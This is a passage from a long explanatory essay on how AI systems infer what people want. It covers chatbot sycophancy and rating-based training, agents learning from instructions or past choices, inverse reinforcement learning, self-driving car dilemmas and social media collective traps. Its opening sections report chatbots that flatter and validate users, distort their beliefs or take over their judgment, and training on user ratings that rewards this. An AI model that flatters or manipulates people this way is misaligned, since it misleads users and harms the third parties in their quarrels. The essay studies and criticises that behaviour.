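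The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. The difference between the two chatbots' effects may therefore have arisen because the validating one made people more stubborn or because the disapproving one made them more contrite. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. This matters less in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in quarrels that the Reddit forum had already judged. Validation had larger effects on both measures in those experiments. All three experiments measured reactions to a single exchange, and mostly what people intended to do rather than what they did.

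The most important result for training is that participants preferred the chatbot that validated them. A company that trained its model on these ratings would reward it for making people less willing to apologize. The advice also affects the other person in the quarrel, who doesn't get to rate it.

### Ratings of conversations that weaken people's judgment

Researchers led by a team at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for similar problems in everyday use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether they could distort a user's beliefs or lead her to let the chatbot make moral judgments or personal decisions for her. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations on relationships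 and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of these problems.

The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. Some conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. In these, users who had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me", gave far fewer thumbs-ups than average. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave more than average, and in the December conversations most such users kept those beliefs.

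This limits how useful later ratings can be. If OpenAI surveyed people a month after they received advice, those who regretted messaging a former partner would probably say so. Someone whom the chatbot had convinced that her neighbors were spying on her would be much less likely to report a problem, because she would still be grateful for the help.

The comparison doesn't show that people liked the conversations because of the risk. Users rated whole conversations, nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply, and few people leave ratings. Someone who asks for a draft message may reasonably prefer a draft to a discussion of her values. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

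Raw ratings also don't necessarily determine how a finished system behaves. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over a user's judgment, collected 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick the best. Choosing by its scores did not much change the share of troubling replies, even though users seemed to prefer them.

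### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate people. Users lost the older models as soon as they received the new one (Willison, 2025), and many were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised to bring GPT-4o back, and by August 12 all paying users could select it again. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) attributes the reversal to complaints about GPT-5's colder manner.

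These users were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. But Altman had said the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and those included the March version that OpenAI restored.

Their wish deserves more weight than a thumbs-up because many of them had used GPT-4o for months, had tried its replacement, and took the time to explain what they missed. A company that overrules people who have thought about what they want needs a better reason than its own view of healthy attachment.

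One possible reason is the harm to some users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot caused these problems, since people also turn to it when they are already unwell. The cases are serious enough to justify safeguards for people in crisis, but they are a weaker reason to take a warm chatbot away from everyone else.

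Another reason is that flattery often fails to give the user what she asked for. If she asks whether her business plan is good, a reply that hides a flaw in it doesn't answer her question, even if she gives it a thumbs-up. Pointing out the flaw is hardly paternalism, because she asked for an honest opinion and believes she is getting one. This argument doesn't apply to someone who says she wants encouragement.

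Much of what people missed about GPT-4o was its warmth, which a chatbot can have without agreeing with everything. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, replies that endorsed participants' behavior affected how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, while a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on either. A company could therefore let users choose the tone and still keep the advice candid. That would not satisfy everyone. According to Fortune (2026), some GPT-4o users also objected to the newer models' guardrails, which discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

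OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that users could now adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of them still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune put this at about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates the demand, because OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying customers, who had to select it in place of the default.

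### What has changed since

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when users' ratings are good. It also planned to try new versions on volunteers first and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Both companies also use written principles in training, and OpenAI's principles explicitly discourage sycophancy.

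In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

OpenAI remained under commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in the same month, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had also done well on a measure of whether users returned daily. OpenAI still adjusts its models' manner in response to what users tell it. Its *Model release notes* describe GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 model, as directly reflecting users' feedback on tone and relevance.

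Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward by subtracting a penalty when a reply agrees with the user. They calculate the smallest correction that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic. The penalty doesn't remove any sycophancy the model already had. Their measure counts only agreement with false beliefs, so a developer has to know which beliefs are false. This is easy when a user gets a sum wrong, but much harder when she describes a quarrel with her sister and the chatbot has heard only her side.

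## AI agents that choose for a person: written instructions versus past choices

A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an AI agent that books flights or buys shares for her may act before she can object. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveler who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. She hadn't thought to rule out long layovers, but her past bookings might have shown that she avoids them. Their experiment tested whether an agent learns more about people's preferences from their instructions or their choices. It is the strongest experimental case for relying on behavior.

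The researchers asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent in their own words, and could look back at their choices while writing. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs similar to the first. For each participant, the researchers gave one agent the earlier choices and another the written instructions, and had both predict the participant's choices from the new pairs. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time.

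Participants had good reason to write clearly, because their bonus could depend on a lottery that an agent picked for them. They didn't know that their new choices would serve as the test, so they had no reason to make those choices match their instructions.

| What the agent knew about the participant | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two of her choices between easy pairs | 68% |
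| Her own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

Past choices had a small but statistically significant advantage over written instructions. Out of 13 new choices, the agent with the past choices got about 9.6 right, compared with 9.2 for the agent with the instructions and 8.5 for one with no information about the person. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, provided they came from pairs where the better lottery wasn't obvious. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 past choices, predicted 75% of the new ones. This is about the same as the agent's score, so the language model wasn't extracting anything from the past choices that the standard model missed.

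The AI-written instructions almost closed the gap, so text can carry the information in the choices. They averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the instructions participants wrote. Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. That seems right, but the AI's instructions summarized behavior and were not an independent account of what the person wanted. The researchers also excluded 23 people who had pasted text into their instructions. Some of them may have had help from a chatbot, which real users could also get.

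The main results were similar with GPT-5.4 in place of Claude, except that instructions written by GPT-5.4 predicted only 71% of choices, no better than the instructions participants wrote. GPT-5.4 predicted 74% when it used the instructions Claude had written.

Participants also chose which of the two agents should decide for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that did better, which is not significantly more than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but they overestimated the difference between the two or got its direction wrong. However, thirteen questions are a noisy test of which agent suits a particular person, so some who picked the "worse" agent may have picked the one that suits them better.

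Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, found a similar problem with email. Fifty people compared invented situations and picked those in which they would rather have an AI draft the message. Afterwards they ranked urgency as the most important factor, but urgency had not predicted their choices at all, while the effort of writing the email had. A rule based on the importance people gave each factor predicted 57.7% of their choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted all factors equally and 61.3% for one based on their behavior.

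People ranked effort almost as high as urgency, so Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a complete inversion of preferences. Urgency may also have had opposite effects that canceled out on average, since participants seemed to want help with urgent routine emails but not with urgent unfamiliar ones. The study was too small to confirm this.

### Predicting a choice and endorsing it

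In both experiments, an agent is scored by whether it matches what people choose, so the score measures how well it predicts their choices. Suppose a participant tells her agent to take the higher average payout, then loses her nerve and picks the safer lottery. The agent that followed her instructions gets that question wrong, even if she would have been happier with its choice. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when impatience or social desirability bias makes what they say differ from what they choose.

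The test also favors past choices because the new lotteries resemble the old ones. If the traveler has never taken a long flight, an agent can't learn from her bookings how she feels about layovers, but she could tell it in one sentence.

Past choices had the largest advantage over written instructions among people whose choices broke a standard axiom of rational choice, in patterns like those the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. The following example of such a pattern uses probabilities from the experiment and invented prizes.

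| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | $30 for certain | 80% chance of $40 |
| Second pair | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $40 |

Many people take the certain $30 in the first pair and the chance of $40 in the second. According to *expected utility theory*, a person multiplies the value she places on each prize, *u*, by its probability. If $0 has a value of 0, taking the certain $30 means that

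*u*($30) > 0.8 × *u*($40).

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × *u*($30) > 0.2 × *u*($40),

so she should take the safer option in the second pair as well. The second pair is just the first with a 75% chance of getting nothing placed in front of it. The *independence axiom* holds that adding the same chance of nothing to both options should not change which one is better.

Each participant had four opportunities to show a pattern of this kind or its reverse. For the quarter of participants who never showed one, the two agents did about equally well. With each additional pattern, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for the agent given instructions and by 2.6 for the agent given past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that participants who showed these patterns had more to explain. Someone who fits the standard theory needs to convey only how much different sums are worth to her,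 while others must also convey how they treat probabilities.

An agent that has learned the pattern will repeat it, which helps the user only if the pattern isn't a mistake. A person may take the certain $30 because she would hate to gamble it away, a concern that matters less in the second pair, where she will probably get nothing whichever option she picks. But she might also be embarrassed by the inconsistency if somebody showed her the arithmetic.

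In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 participants, mostly students, whether they wanted lotteries chosen for them according to each of six rules. The rules included the independence axiom and transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. About 85% accepted each rule, and only about 10% accepted rules that prescribed the opposite. Participants then made choices that often broke the rules they had accepted. The researchers showed them each conflict in neutral language and let them change their choices, drop the rule or leave both unchanged.

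| What participants did about a conflict | All six rules | Independence axiom only |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 34% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 16% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 47% |
| Made other changes | 3% | 3% |

An agent trained on these people's original choices would therefore have learned many choices they would have taken back. The case is much weaker for the Allais pattern, which breaks the independence axiom. People most often left those conflicts unresolved, perhaps because they were tired, didn't follow the explanation or were content to be inconsistent.

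In a follow-up with 500 people online, participants changed their choices 31% of the time when those choices conflicted with the independence axiom, and just as often when they conflicted with the opposite rule and participants had accepted that rule. Some may have simply deferred to whichever rule was on the screen. People who scored above average on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were about as likely to drop the axiom as to obey it. It is therefore unclear whether people's first or revised choices reflect what they want in this case, and an agent that "corrected" everyone's Allais choices would overrule many people who had seen the conflict and kept their choices.

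### Working backward from behavior to goals

An agent that only imitates its user will also copy her mistakes, and it will have little basis for choosing when a situation is new to both of them. To do better, it needs to know what she was trying to achieve. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns behavior that earns a high score from a *reward function*, which rates each action in each situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the search for a reward function that would explain observed behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, set out the problem and assumed that the observed behavior was optimal.

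Later versions often assume that people tend to choose what is best for them but make random errors. With two options, this gives the same formula that developers use for reward models. If a woman chooses donuts over a salad two times out of three, the program infers that she prefers donuts. But many human errors aren't random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. The program could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

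Watching him for longer would not fix this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function *R*, which is what she wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, *p*(*R*). If the woman with the news app always opens gossip, at least three explanations fit:

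- She wants gossip and chooses what she wants.
- She wants to avoid gossip but always chooses what she wants least.
- She has no goals at all, and her planner opens gossip regardless.

The second explanation reverses both her goal and her planner. The planner −*p* does for any goal what *p* would do for the opposite goal, so −*p* with the goal −*R* produces exactly the same behavior as *p* with *R*. Both explanations therefore predict the same behavior in every possible situation, and no further observation of her behavior can show which is correct.

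When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Adding two minus signs takes very little code, so the explanation that the reader is perfectly perverse is about as simple as the explanation that the reader is rational.

The simplest explanations of her behavior are useless. One is that she has no goals, and another is that everything she does is exactly what she wants, much as Rothbard claimed. Both require little more than a description of what she does. A realistic explanation is probably longer because it must also specify her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate or wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer but don't prove it.

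They conclude that a program needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that it can't deduce these from behavior. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

A designer can rule out the perverse reader with an assumption nobody would dispute, so she is not much of a practical worry. The result matters more where reasonable people disagree. The Allais pattern is equally consistent with valuing certainty for its own sake and with wanting only money but misjudging probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

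The assumptions also affect what counts as manipulation. A system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then sees them buy the products may infer that people like the products. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, it could instead infer that it has pushed people into acting against their goals, which haven't changed. But a system that pursued a person's goals perfectly might also have reason to take decisions away from her whenever she was likely to make a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their framework doesn't yet capture self-determination.

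### Assuming how people go wrong

Evans and colleagues supply the missing assumptions with a model of human error. In their model, people may have false beliefs and may discount delayed rewards so steeply that they abandon their own plans. A reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience.

Suppose a woman values a meal at a vegetarian cafe at 10 and a donut at 6, and that *k* is 1. At the start of her walk, the donut shop is 3 steps away and the cafe 5, so the donut counts for 6/4 = 1.5 and the cafe for 10/6, or about 1.7, and she sets off for the cafe. Her route takes her past the donut shop, where the donut counts for 6 and the cafe, still 2 steps away, for about 3.3, so she goes in and has a donut. If she had foreseen this, she might have taken a longer route to avoid the shop.

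Evans and colleagues' program calculates how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs and impatience are, given the routes a person takes. In one test, a simulated person ate at the donut shop on two of three walks but took a detour to the cafe on the other. The program calculated a 0.59 probability that she preferred the cafe. A program that allowed only for random errors inferred that she preferred donuts.

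When 50 people judged the same walks, 54% thought the woman preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is too close to an even split to be much of an endorsement. The program also treats temptation as a mistake only because its designers defined her preference as the value she would give each meal without discounting for delay. That definition favors her judgment when planning the walk over her judgment outside the donut shop. Bernheim and Rangel saw no way to justify favoring one over the other from choices alone.

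Kleinberg and colleagues make a broader version of this proposal in *The Inversion Problem*. They compare a program that learns from behavior to a submarine commander with sonar. The commander knows only how long each echo takes to return, and needs physics to turn that time into a distance. A program likewise needs psychology to infer what people want or believe from what they do. This approach has had modest success in search engines. People tend to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down. Researchers measured this tendency by tracking people's eyes, and search engines could then allow for it when learning from clicks.

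It worked because the error was specific and researchers could measure it separately, but the data needed to do this are often missing. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, yet Kleinberg and colleagues know of no diagnostic program that accounts for fatigue. The training data typically don't include how long the radiologist had been working. They acknowledge that general techniques for combining psychology with machine learning don't yet exist. Even an imperfect model could still help if it led a program to treat a click on tempting content as weaker evidence than other clicks.

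### Giving the agent both words and behavior

What people say can also narrow down what their behavior means. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to carry a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. In their example, somebody demonstrates a path that curves around the laptop and stays close to the person, and says only "Stay away". The demonstration alone could mean that the robot should avoid the laptop, stay near the person or move in curves, and the words alone don't specify what to stay away from. Together they suggest that the robot should keep away from the laptop.

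The system uses a language model to compare the demonstrated path with the shortest one and fill in what the instruction leaves out. The language model then marks which facts about the scene matter, such as the laptop's position, and training penalizes the reward function for responding to other facts. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn from both language and demonstrations, with up to 4.7 times less data.

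In these tests, the words and the demonstration were each incomplete, but they agreed. The task is harder when an agent's user says one thing and does another. Ellis and Huang found that a participant's instructions and past choices led to different predictions on roughly one in four questions. When they gave an agent both kinds of information, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. They suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but they didn't test this. Someone who switches from one model to the other may change how much her instructions count without knowing it.

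An agent could instead bring such conflicts to the user by drafting instructions from her past choices, as Claude did in the experiment, and asking her to strike out any habit she doesn't want it to continue. She can't easily do that with a list of 13 lotteries. Ellis and Huang did not let participants edit the drafts, so we can't tell from their experiment how much editing would help. It wouldn't resolve every conflict, since Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left more than a third of theirs unresolved even with both sides in front of them.

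## Self-driving cars and social media: rules people endorse for all but do not follow alone

Suppose a father wants fewer cars outside his son's school but drives the boy there every morning because the traffic makes walking dangerous. If an AI agent pointed out that his words conflict with his habit, he would see no reason to change either. He thinks all the parents should drive less, but he keeps driving because the others still do. He would gladly leave the car at home if they did too, so his driving doesn't make him a hypocrite or weak-willed.

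### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan studied a deadlier problem of this kind in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015; published in *Science* in 2016). They ran six online surveys, each with 182 to 451 American participants, who imagined a self-driving car that must either hit pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, approval fell to 23%.

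Participants felt differently about the cars they might buy themselves. These median answers come from three of the surveys.

| Question | Median answer out of 100 |
|---|---|
| What is the most moral way to program a car, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimize deaths)? | 85 |
| How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a family member to save more people? | 19 |
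| How likely are you to buy a car that would protect you both, even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians? | 50 |
| How likely are you to buy a self-driving car if the government requires such cars to minimize deaths? | 21 |
| How likely are you to buy one if there is no such requirement? | 59 |

In another survey, participants divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. They gave the self-sacrificing program a median of 50 points both when judging how moral it was and when considering other people's cars, but 33 when considering what they would buy.

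These answers are consistent with each other. Suppose eleven people will be in one such accident, ten on foot and one in the car, and each is equally likely to be the passenger. If all cars protect their passengers, each person has a 10 in 11 chance of dying. If all cars minimize deaths, the chance is 1 in 11, so everyone is far safer under the second rule. But a person's own car affects her safety only when she is the passenger, and then a protective program saves her life, so she is safer with a protective car whatever other people buy.

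A law could solve this problem, but participants didn't want one. Their average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, although they objected less to enforcing it on algorithms than on human drivers. A designer would have been wrong to infer from their moral judgments that they wanted the rule imposed on them.

They may also have been right to oppose it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could lead to more deaths by putting people off self-driving cars, which by one estimate they cite could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year. If all its traffic were self-driving, the cars would prevent 900 of those deaths, and the sacrifice rule would prevent 10 more. Suppose also that both numbers fall in proportion to the cars' share of traffic. At a 50% share, the cars would save 450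 lives a year without the rule and 455 with it. But if the rule deterred enough buyers to reduce that share to 49%, they would save only about 446.

Nobody in these surveys bought a car, so the gap is between two kinds of stated preference. Participants admitted wanting the selfish car, which suggests they were fairly candid, but real buyers might think mostly about price. The scenarios also specified exactly who would die, whereas a real car would have to act on uncertain predictions. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that such dilemmas are probably rare.

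Later papers question how general the conflict is. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) notes that participants who imagined riding alone still slightly preferred to buy the car that minimizes deaths, and that most cars carry only the driver. This narrows the problem, though a parent usually buys one car to commute and drive the children. *Autonomous Vehicles an overview on system, cyber security, risks, issues* (2023) suggests that the answers conflicted because participants had too little information, and that they should have considered the situation as both passenger and pedestrian. That might change some answers, but the person in the eleven-person example understands both positions and still has a reason to buy the protective car.

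In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) found that people in a virtual driving experiment mostly steered to spare the greatest number of human figures. This supports the finding that people want to minimize deaths, but the experiment didn't test which car they would buy.

### An app that everyone uses and nobody wants

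A group can also get stuck with something that every member would rather be without. In this invented example, each number measures how well off one student is compared with a world without the app.

| | All the other students use the app | None of them uses it |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −2 | −4 |
| She doesn't | −5 | 0 |

If everyone uses the app, each student is at −2. Any student who left alone would miss the invitations and the jokes and fall to −5, so everyone stays. But everyone would vote to get rid of the app.

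A system that learns only from individual choices would see that she opens the app every day. If it offered her money to quit, she would want at least 3, the difference between −2 and −5, and the system would conclude that the app was worth 3 to her. But she would pay up to 2 for nobody to have it. If the system asked whether she wants to quit, she would truthfully say no, so it would have to ask whether she would want to quit if the others did too.

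This student would refuse a restriction on herself alone but would pay for one on everybody, so her problem isn't weak self-control. By contrast, the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment who set time limits on their own apps were restricting only themselves.

The app's owner can make it look more valuable without improving it. If new features make life without the app worse, so that leaving alone puts a student at −6, she will want to be paid 4 to quit instead of 3, although she is still at −2 while using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, note that TikTok hides comments and X blocks full threads from people without accounts. They suggest that regulators look closely at features whose main effect is to make things worse for people who don't use a platform.

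To see how the student gets into this position, let *n* be the share of other students on the app, and suppose that its effects change in proportion to *n*. Then

using the app: −4 + 2*n*

not using it: −5*n*.

She joins when the first number is higher, which happens once *n* is above 4/7, or about 57%. At that point she is at about −2.9 whether or not she joins. As more people join, the app improves for her, but she never gets back to 0. Bursztyn and colleagues describe real platforms similarly. The first users join because they enjoy the product, and later ones increasingly join because staying away has become unpleasant.

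A common rule would need more enforcement for the cars than for the app. Even if everyone else had a self-sacrificing car, each buyer would still be safer in a protective one, so somebody would have to keep enforcing the rule. The students only need a way to leave the app together. Once they have all left, none of them wants to go back, because using it alone is worth −4.

### What students would pay to leave together

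Bursztyn and colleagues looked for this pattern among more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then drew an offer at random, and a student could receive it only if her answers implied she would accept. A student who exaggerated her price therefore risked missing an offer she would have accepted.

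Next, the students named a price for leaving when all other participating students at their university were also being asked to leave for money. Finally, they said what they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students, including themselves, to deactivate their accounts. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an early draft of the study, describes the procedure most fully. The researchers told students that the large deactivation would go ahead if the team recruited two thirds of the students at their university.

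| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users leave alone | need $55 | need $47 |
| Users leave while other participants are asked to leave | need $39 | need $37 |
| All participants leave: average for users | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| All participants leave: average including nonusers | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |
| Users who attach a negative value to the app in the joint deactivation | 60% | 46% |

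The average user wanted to be paid to leave on their own but would have paid for everyone to leave. For TikTok, the amounts were $55 and $24. Taken at face value, they imply that being the only one without TikTok was $79 worse for users than nobody in the group having it, just as the 3 and the 2 in the example add up to 5. For Instagram, the total is $53.

The researchers asked users who wanted a platform gone why they stayed. The most common reason was fear of missing out, which 76% gave for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. Some also mentioned addiction, so a student can both have a self-control problem and be trapped by other people's use.

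Students may have doubted that the joint deactivation would happen. On average, they gave the Instagram deactivation about a 45% chance, but those who thought it more likely valued the app even less. The researchers worried that students might simply dislike digital products or big technology companies, so they ran the same experiment with navigation apps. Students valued those positively even when everyone would lose them. That result addresses a general dislike of apps, but some students may still have thought TikTok in particular was bad for their classmates, a concern few people have about maps.

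Judging by the payments, a majority of users would get rid of TikTok but not Instagram. But when the researchers simply asked students whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, only 33% of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57% of Instagram users. The two questions weren't equivalent, since a student might welcome a month off TikTok with her classmates and still want it to exist. Some Instagram users may also have found it easy to say yes because their answer had no consequences. The experiment is good evidence that individual demand can hide a wish for a common rule, but weaker evidence of which rule students want.

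The early draft also includes hypothetical questions about other products. Among people who had bought luxury brands for themselves, 44% said they would prefer a world without any of those brands, and 91% of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. No money depended on these answers, so they warrant more caution.

### Laws about feeds

Governments have begun to regulate how platforms choose what people see, which no user could do alone. Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer "at least one option" for a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, as Slachmuijlder explains in *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* The strictest rules apply to services that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list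 of these services in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

An option is of little use if the app keeps undoing it. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this in 2025 and won. The court ordered Meta to let people switch easily between feeds where they view them, and to keep their choice when they checked their messages or closed the app. An appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the penalty for ignoring it. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), Bits of Freedom reports that at least 4% of users still had the old interface two months after many others got the new one, but that Meta now seems to comply. Meta has taken the case to the highest Dutch court.

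Slachmuijlder reports that Minnesota has passed a Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act. She says it requires platforms to give users accessible controls for saying what content they want, and limits algorithms that ignore those preferences. This goes further than offering a choice between two feeds, because the platform has to act on what users tell it.

Australia's parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care Act on November 25, 2026. Under the plan the prime minister announced in *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms will have to notify users and let them choose whether the app opens to a feed with personalized recommendations or one from the accounts they follow. The plan does not specify the order of posts, as GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out, although news coverage sometimes calls the change a switch to time-ordered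 feeds. The government is still consulting on the detailed rules, and the wider duty takes effect after 12 months. A company that breaches the duty could be penalized up to A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The Australian Greens wanted a stricter rule requiring platforms to get a user's explicit consent before showing her an algorithmic feed, as Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* reports. The campaign group Teach Us Consent supports the same rule and is now calling for it in Britain, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026). The difference between the rules matters most for people who ignore the notification. If they behave like the employees in the pension study, many will keep whichever feed they are given, and their inaction will be weak evidence of which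 one they want.

These laws address a different problem from the one the students had. Someone who switches to a feed of accounts she follows can still see her friends' posts, so she doesn't need everyone else to switch too. She needs the platform to offer that feed and respect her choice, and a law can require this for all users. A law that only requires a choice of feed does little for someone who wishes her whole campus would leave Instagram. It might help her indirectly if so many people switched that others stopped tailoring their posts to the algorithm.

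### Who pays for a common rule

In a September 2026 YouGov poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, however, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones. These users may know best what the algorithm is good for, or the algorithm may be part of the reason they use social media so much, but the poll doesn't show which.

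If the country voted on abolishing algorithmic feeds, people who rarely open the apps would count as much as those who spend hours on them, and they could easily support a ban that would mainly affect others. A single vote also almost never decides the result, so even a heavy user could vote for the feed she thinks respectable without expecting to lose the one she enjoys. The students' answers about leaving together are better evidence in this respect, since they stood to lose both money and their own access. The nonusers, however, had no account to lose, and their answers raised the average payment for getting rid of TikTok from $24 to $43. Some of them may have felt left out, which is a real harm from other people's use, while others may have merely disapproved of how their classmates spent their time.

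Meta and other platforms have repeatedly said in response to such polls that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but engage less when they get one (Hutchinson, 2026, *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*). But people who wanted to spend less time scrolling would also engage less, so the drop doesn't show that users were wrong about what they wanted. Time-ordered feeds may still not achieve everything their supporters hope for, since experiments have not found that they make people less hostile to their political opponents.

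Rules that apply to everyone can also bind people who are content as they are. In the students' experiment, 40% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users did not attach a negative value to the app. Instagram's average was negative only because those who wanted it gone felt more strongly than those who wanted to keep it. A majority vote among its users would therefore have kept Instagram for the month, but a decision based on the sum of what they would pay or accept would have shut it down. Neither method is obviously fairer, because votes ignore how much people care and payments give more influence to students with money to spare.

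Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that directly restricting adults' use of social media makes sense, partly because many people benefit from it. They favor measures such as regulating particular features, warning labels and perhaps moderate taxes. Australia's law avoids much of this objection by letting each user choose whether to use the algorithm. Its communications minister, Anika Wells, expects many Australians to choose it because they find it enjoyable or useful, according to Nukta's *Australia introduces digital duty of care bill*. The opposition mainly objected to the wider duty of care, saying its penalties could encourage platforms to restrict lawful speech.

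People who want to leave an app together can also do so without binding anyone else. In the invented example, each student could promise to quit only if two thirds of the others did. Nobody would have to give anything up until enough had promised. Once they had, those who left would be at about −1.7 instead of −2 even if the remaining third stayed, and that third would then have reason to follow. Some members of Bursztyn's team have founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to spend time away from social media together. They say it is an open question whether many people will use such services. An AI agent acting for each student could help by asking her privately what she would do if the others left, since it can't learn that from her record of use.

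## Assistants trained on written principles, and the objection that they moralize

An agent that asked each student privately whether she would leave an app would need a rule about how hard to press her. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published rules for how their AI should treat people. An assistant trained on such rules is guided partly by ideals that someone other than the user wrote in advance.

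### Training a model on its own criticism

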